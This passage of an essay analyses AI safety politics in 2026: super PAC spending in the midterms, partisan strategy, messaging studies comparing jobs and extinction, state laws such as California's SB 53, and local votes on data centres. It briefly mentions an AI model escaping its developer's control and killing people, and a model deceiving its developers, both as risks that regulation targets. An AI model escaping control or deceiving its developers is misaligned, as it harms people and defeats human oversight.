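Guardrails Alliance also attacked Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles who had Leading the Future's support and faced a democratic socialist. Gage counts the race among Guardrails Alliance's five successes, although it was still too close to call the morning after the election. The Democratic landslide wouldn't explain a defeat for Gomez, but a swing to the left within the party could.

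Local votes against data centres also depend less on party loyalty, since voters could oppose a building without choosing a party. Hashim thinks AI decided some of these local contests but not most votes for Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, sees a larger effect and argues that anger about data centres helped Democrats in several important races. Researchers could test this by comparing the gains of Democrats who campaigned on AI with those of similar Democrats who didn't. A campaign could also show its AI ads in randomly chosen areas and compare the results with those elsewhere.

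### What the Republican losses may mean

Public First and Leading the Future supported politicians in both parties so that they would have allies whichever party won. But most of the Republicans they supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

AI money probably did not cause these defeats, since the ads hardly mentioned AI and Republicans were losing everywhere. The defeats matter more for their effect on who remains in Congress. Republicans in swing districts have the most reason to work with Democrats, because they need some Democratic voters to win re-election. Many of the Republicans who remain come from safe districts, where they mainly fear losing a primary to another Republican. AI safety advocates could therefore end up with allies mostly in one party even if Republican voters agree with them.

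Public First's own choices may have added to the problem. In Alabama it spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he lost the general election. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also reports that it spent $263,000 on the primary campaign of the Nebraska senator Pete Ricketts, who kept his seat. Republicans may remember its part in unseating Evans better than the smaller sum it spent on Ricketts.

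Advocates still need Republican votes despite the landslide. If Hashim's early figures hold, Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so it would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. A treaty would also need at least that many Republican senators, and Trump would have to submit it to the Senate first.

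### Lovely's case for partisan attacks

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks AI safety advocates worry too much about support from one party. He agrees that it would be bad if the right became hostile to AI safety, but argues that once an issue is popular and gets enough attention, attacks from one party don't make the popular position look worse. Instead, they hurt the politicians on the unpopular side, who then have a reason to give way.

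Lovely mainly wants to change Trump's mind, because Trump will probably be president for two more years and may be the only person who could impose a freeze on frontier AI development by himself. To make him care about AI, advocates need help from people with large audiences, many of whom are partisan. Lovely would also fund right-wing groups that worry about AI. He doubts they would refuse money from someone who also funds the left, since companies routinely give to both parties.

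He supports his argument with examples of politicians who responded to unpopularity. They are suggestive, but most of them have another explanation.

Lovely's first example is Trump's retreat on tariffs. In April 2025 Trump suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them. Democrats had attacked them fiercely, but investors were also selling American government bonds, and Trump said he had been watching the bond market. A better example for Lovely's argument came that November, when Trump removed tariffs on foods such as beef and coffee ten days after Democrats won elections by campaigning on the cost of living.

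Financial markets gave Trump a reason to drop the tariffs, but they would probably discourage him from pausing AI development, because a pause could cause share prices to fall. Lovely acknowledges that it will be very hard to persuade Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market.

Lovely also cites Minneapolis, where Trump scaled back a large immigration operation in early 2026. He did so after federal agents shot dead two residents there in January and several Republicans called for an investigation, so it isn't clear what Democratic attacks would have achieved alone.

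His example from the other side is Joe Biden, whose handling of the Mexican border was unpopular. Republican attacks did not make Biden want a looser border, and in June 2024 he restricted asylum. This supports Lovely's argument, but another episode that year doesn't. In February, Trump urged Senate Republicans to reject a bill to tighten the border, and they blocked it even though one of their own senators had helped negotiate it. They wanted a stricter border, but they also wanted to keep the issue for the election. A party that is winning votes by attacking its opponents over AI might also be tempted to block a bill it agrees with.

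Lovely's last example is how ordinary people reacted when Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record car number plates. Many right-wing social media users agreed with him, writing something like "Bernie sucks, but this is based". Their posts show that people can accept an idea from a politician they dislike. But people who turned against the idea because Sanders supported it would have had no reason to say so, and many conservatives already disliked government surveillance.

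### When attacks work and when they don't

Other cases suggest that public support is not enough to pass a policy. After a gunman killed 20 children at a Connecticut school in 2012, polls found that about nine in ten Americans wanted background checks on more gun sales. Democrats campaigned hard for them, and in 2013 a bill got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of what it needed. Most Republicans still opposed it, apparently because the voters who cared most about guns were against it. The Kyoto climate treaty was also popular, but the Senate never ratified it.

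The climate research on party cues also counts against Lovely's claim. In Merkley and Stecula's experiment, endorsements by Democratic politicians made the issue look worse to Republicans. Lovely could answer that he is talking about issues with more attention and broader support. AI clearly has the support, but it may not yet have enough attention, since fewer than one voter in 200 names it as the most important issue.

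Trump's behaviour is the most relevant test so far, and the result is mixed. His tone softened when criticism grew in September and October, as Lovely would predict. But he still opposed robust regulation two weeks after his party's worst result in decades, which is some evidence that partisan pressure won't force a quick change of policy.

Attacks seem to work best when one person can reverse a decision quickly, as Trump did with tariffs. They are less useful for passing a law that needs votes from the party under attack. Attacks might therefore help secure an order from Trump to freeze AI development, but another president could cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. A lasting law or a treaty would probably need Republican votes, so advocates who want one have much more reason to protect their relationships with Republicans.

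A movement can do both if different groups do each. Democrats can attack Republicans who vote with the industry while conservative groups make the case to Republican voters in their own way. Attacking Democrats who side with the industry, as Guardrails Alliance did with Gomez, also makes it harder to dismiss the whole cause as a Democratic campaign. But donors may draw the wrong lesson from November and give only to Democrats, who look like winners for now.

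### Less of a party fight elsewhere

Party conflict over AI has been milder in Europe. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the main centre-left and centre-right groups, though voters' views differ somewhat by party, for example in Germany.

In Britain, a Conservative government held the Bletchley summit and set up an institute to test advanced models. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election, though it later replaced "safety" with "security" in the name. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Ministers seem to have felt little pressure to act quickly because the parties were not divided over AI.

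## Can a broad coalition win laws without losing sight of extinction risk?

British ministers can put off an AI bill because few voters would punish them for it. Supporters of a coalition hope to change that by campaigning on existential risk alongside concerns that already draw people to town hall meetings. This would bring in many more people, but most would join for other reasons, and the coalition might win laws that do nothing to reduce extinction risk.

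### What people worry about

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. Existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the same survey, report that people thought war, climate change, mental health and unemployment were more important problems than AI as a whole.

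Many people can share a concern even if it ranks last. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the survey as showing that around 60% of people worry about losing control of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, says the Seismic Foundation found only 36%, down from 67% two years earlier. The two figures may come from different questions, but even the lower one is more than a third of the public. The survey took place 15 months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so extinction might rank higher today.

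Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, and needs allies who have power of their own. He told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the symptoms and sees the disease as a set of investors and executives who are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. Left-wing organisers usually centre campaigns on the people most affected because, McCoy says, those people fight hardest.

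John Sherman of the AI Risk Network wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. He thinks that to most people, AI safety experts sound like strangers speaking a foreign language.

McCoy is probably right about power, but his diagnosis only partly fits extinction risk. An elected government could also lose control of an AI it didn't understand. Even if a coalition broke up the largest AI companies and taxed their owners, a smaller company could still build an AI that causes human extinction.

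### Which messages make people want to act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. They asked which messages would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best overall and those about extinction did worst, although extinction ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

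The paper suggests three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed from other fields and have no direct evidence that these ideas explain reactions to AI. Two of the four also worked for the Seismic Foundation, which was already campaigning on everyday harms.

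The test pitted messages against each other, so it can show that messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, but not that people are indifferent to extinction. It also relied on people predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat of losing them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, the group that studied Just Stop Oil, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction again came last on an index that combined several measures of willingness to act. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

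| Theme | American message test, 2025 | British trial, 2026 (index score) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Most compelling | 58 |
| Children | Also highly compelling | Not tested separately |
| Human relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction | Least compelling | 14 |

The index appears to be relative to the top theme, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act. The result for jobs suggests that surveys of concern can be a poor guide to what makes people act, since many people worry about losing work but other harms are better at motivating them.

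*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, called this distance between worrying and taking part the "mobilization gap". The LessWrong post describes the same gap in practice. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest march, in London in February 2026, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

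That comparison is unfair to the marchers, because signing a petition takes a minute. The London march was also about more than extinction. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that a coalition that marched there that month, apparently at the same event, wanted binding citizens' assemblies on AI as well as a global pause on frontier research. Adding a more familiar demand evidently wasn't enough to draw a crowd. The Pennsylvania petition opposed a particular building that a local government could block.

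### Does extinction distract people from present harms?

Some researchers who study bias and misinformation have their own reason to avoid joining a coalition. Since 2023, they have complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in all, most of them American and the rest British.

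Three groups of participants read five news headlines with a few lines of text under each. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about present harms such as bias, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

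The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

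*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, another LessWrong post, cites this study and argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. This seems right about individuals, at least over the few minutes of an experiment. But a legislature has limited time, and a committee that spends its year on chatbots for children may not get to frontier models. The coalition's critics also worry about the reverse effect, that talk of jobs and data centres will crowd out talk of extinction, which the article's main analysis doesn't address.

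### The evidence for plain talk

A few results favour talking about extinction directly. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people with the same questionnaire before and after a Harvard talk and debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a priority. But these people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book.

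The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a talk to content creators in Berkeley by Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade. He said that when he tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", they usually want to hear more. The same article reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. One of its collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Views measure curiosity, and the creator's existing audience probably contributed more to the view count than the message did.

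ControlAI's work with politicians is more impressive. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a team of three used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. The post opposes using that argument with the general public, which makes its praise for ControlAI's work more believable. But politicians risk little by making a public statement, and Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

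Talking plainly about extinction risk may therefore work well with people who will listen for an hour or whose job is to think about policy, while messages about everyday harms do better with people who give the subject only a few seconds. An organisation could use both, as long as it didn't hide either message from the other's audience.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

The AI industry's opponents won their biggest victory in Washington through an alliance of groups with little in common. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and so did 17 Republican governors who didn't want Washington to overrule them. Child safety groups feared losing laws on social media and chatbots. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against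 imitating their voices. Encode and other AI safety groups also lobbied against the clause.

Two days before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz. It would have shortened the ban to five years and spared laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, provided those laws did not burden AI companies too much. Critics said this condition would make the exemptions nearly worthless, and Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. The Senate then removed the whole clause by 99 votes to 1.

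The margin exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, because the clause was doomed once the compromise collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Public anger seems to have played a limited part, since internet searches for "AI regulation" were still close to zero that July. Organised groups and state officials did most of the campaigning against the clause, and they could cite polls in which most voters agreed with them.

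The vote didn't make any AI system safer by itself. It kept states free to pass safety laws, and three of them soon did.

### What the state laws require

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the first American law aimed directly at the developers of the most advanced AI. The largest developers have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and killing more than 50 people. New York signed a similar law in December.

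In July 2026 Illinois added annual independent audits, with almost no opposition in its legislature. The three states cover roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to an estimate in the LessWrong post.

These laws do address existential risk, though weakly. An audit or a whistleblower might reveal a danger that a company would rather hide. But none of the three requires an independent test before a company releases a model, and a developer can comply by describing a risk, even if it then takes that risk. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

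Specialists did more than popular anger to pass the California law. Its sponsors included two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The bill also drew on a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had brought together after vetoing the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic endorsed it. This looks a lot like the expert strategy, helped by voters' support for the idea.

California passed SB 53, which dealt with catastrophic risk, in the same session as the country's first law on companion chatbots, which dealt with children. Neither bill had to wait for the other, and safety advocates kept extinction on the agenda by having their own bill.

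The laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and tied some federal funding to states dropping those laws. A bipartisan draft in Congress would have frozen state rules on developing AI models for three years.

### The votes on data centres

Data centres have drawn the strongest public opposition, and the most successful at the ballot box. In April 2026 Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city with a large data centre project that Trump supported, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that organisers hoped other towns would copy it. Monterey Park in California then banned data centres permanently by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently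 ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in these contests opposed the data centres and that citizens had started more than half of the measures.

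Local groups turned this feeling into votes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that helped ten cities and villages change their charters to limit large data centres. All ten measures passed, several with more than 70% of the vote, even though a group linked to the super PAC Leading the Future spent heavily in the state.

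Hardly any of this was about extinction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills. In Memphis, Black-led groups had been fighting pollution from Elon Musk's AI data centre well before the national campaign took off.

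The votes restrain the industry but probably reduce catastrophic risk very little. A city council can't tell whether a data centre will train a dangerous model or stream films, so a ban stops both. A blocked company can look for another site, and its existing data centres keep running. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* points out that city restrictions have much less force than a state ban. At least 11 states were considering a pause on construction that spring. If several large states adopted one, computing power might become scarce enough to slow the leading developers, though some of them would build abroad.

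None of the ballot measures required companies to test their models, and residents who had won lower electricity bills would have no particular reason to ask for testing next.

### Can a law about one harm grow to cover another?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to rules that also protect against catastrophe. After a chatbot contributes to a suicide, for example, politicians might require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. Inspectors could later use the same powers to look for more dangerous behaviour. The paper acknowledges that lawmakers might stop at an age limit or a content warning.

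The LessWrong post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm material on Instagram and other sites. Her father campaigned for years, and the law that followed in 2023 went far beyond self-harm. It imposed duties on many kinds of online platform, with a regulator to enforce them. The government has since extended it to AI chatbots. Parliament has kept the law even though half a million people signed a petition to repeal it.

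This is good evidence that a law about one harm can expand, but this one expanded to cover other things people see on a screen. It has not given anyone the power to inspect a model before release or halt a training run.

Environmental campaigners had an easier job in this respect. Transformer credits the climate movement with linking familiar problems such as traffic pollution to long-term warming. Burning less petrol reduces both, so someone who wanted only clean air still supported a remedy for climate change. But keeping children off chatbots doesn't make a frontier model any safer. Advocates would do better to choose measures such as independent testing or whistleblower protection, which would help worried parents and could also expose a model that deceives its developers.

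### Have the other causes taken over?

Leicht's prediction that allied causes would take over an AI safety movement has not clearly come true. The campaign against data centres is much larger than AI safety, but its members formed their own groups, more than 800 in 49 states by the LessWrong post's count, rather than taking over anything safety advocates had built. They would have formed these groups even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

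Popular causes are more likely to take over a coalition during negotiations, when politicians can satisfy supporters of those causes and drop the other issues. Blackburn's compromise would have protected children and musicians but blocked laws on catastrophic risk for five years. The allies held together, apparently because they didn't trust the exemptions rather than because child safety groups insisted on keeping laws about frontier models. A more carefully written offer might have split them.

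The organisers' reply, that extinction gets no attention without other causes, is also too strong. Specialists led the efforts that passed laws on catastrophic risk in California and New York, and an Anthropic employee's resignation put extinction on the front pages in September 2026 without the help of a large coalition. But AI safety groups probably couldn't have defeated the ban on state laws by themselves. They had few voters behind them, while the governors, attorneys general and child safety groups had influence in both parties.

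Coalitions therefore look more useful for blocking a bill than for writing one. People can oppose a clause for different reasons, but to pass a law they have to agree on what it says. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, which labour unions and a conservative think tank signed, avoids this problem by using broad principles such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". The institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters supported human oversight of AI, but "human oversight" could mean anything from a moderator reading a chatbot's replies to a ban on superintelligence.

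Advocates are less likely to lose sight of extinction risk if they keep their own organisations, draft their own bills, and ask allies for help when an opponent tries to block those bills. The allies will want something in return, perhaps support for a pause on data centres, which some safety researchers consider useless. The hardest test for the coalition would be a federal bill that combined strong protection for children with a freeze on state rules for frontier models. Child safety groups would then have to choose between standing by their AI safety allies and getting most of what they had asked for.
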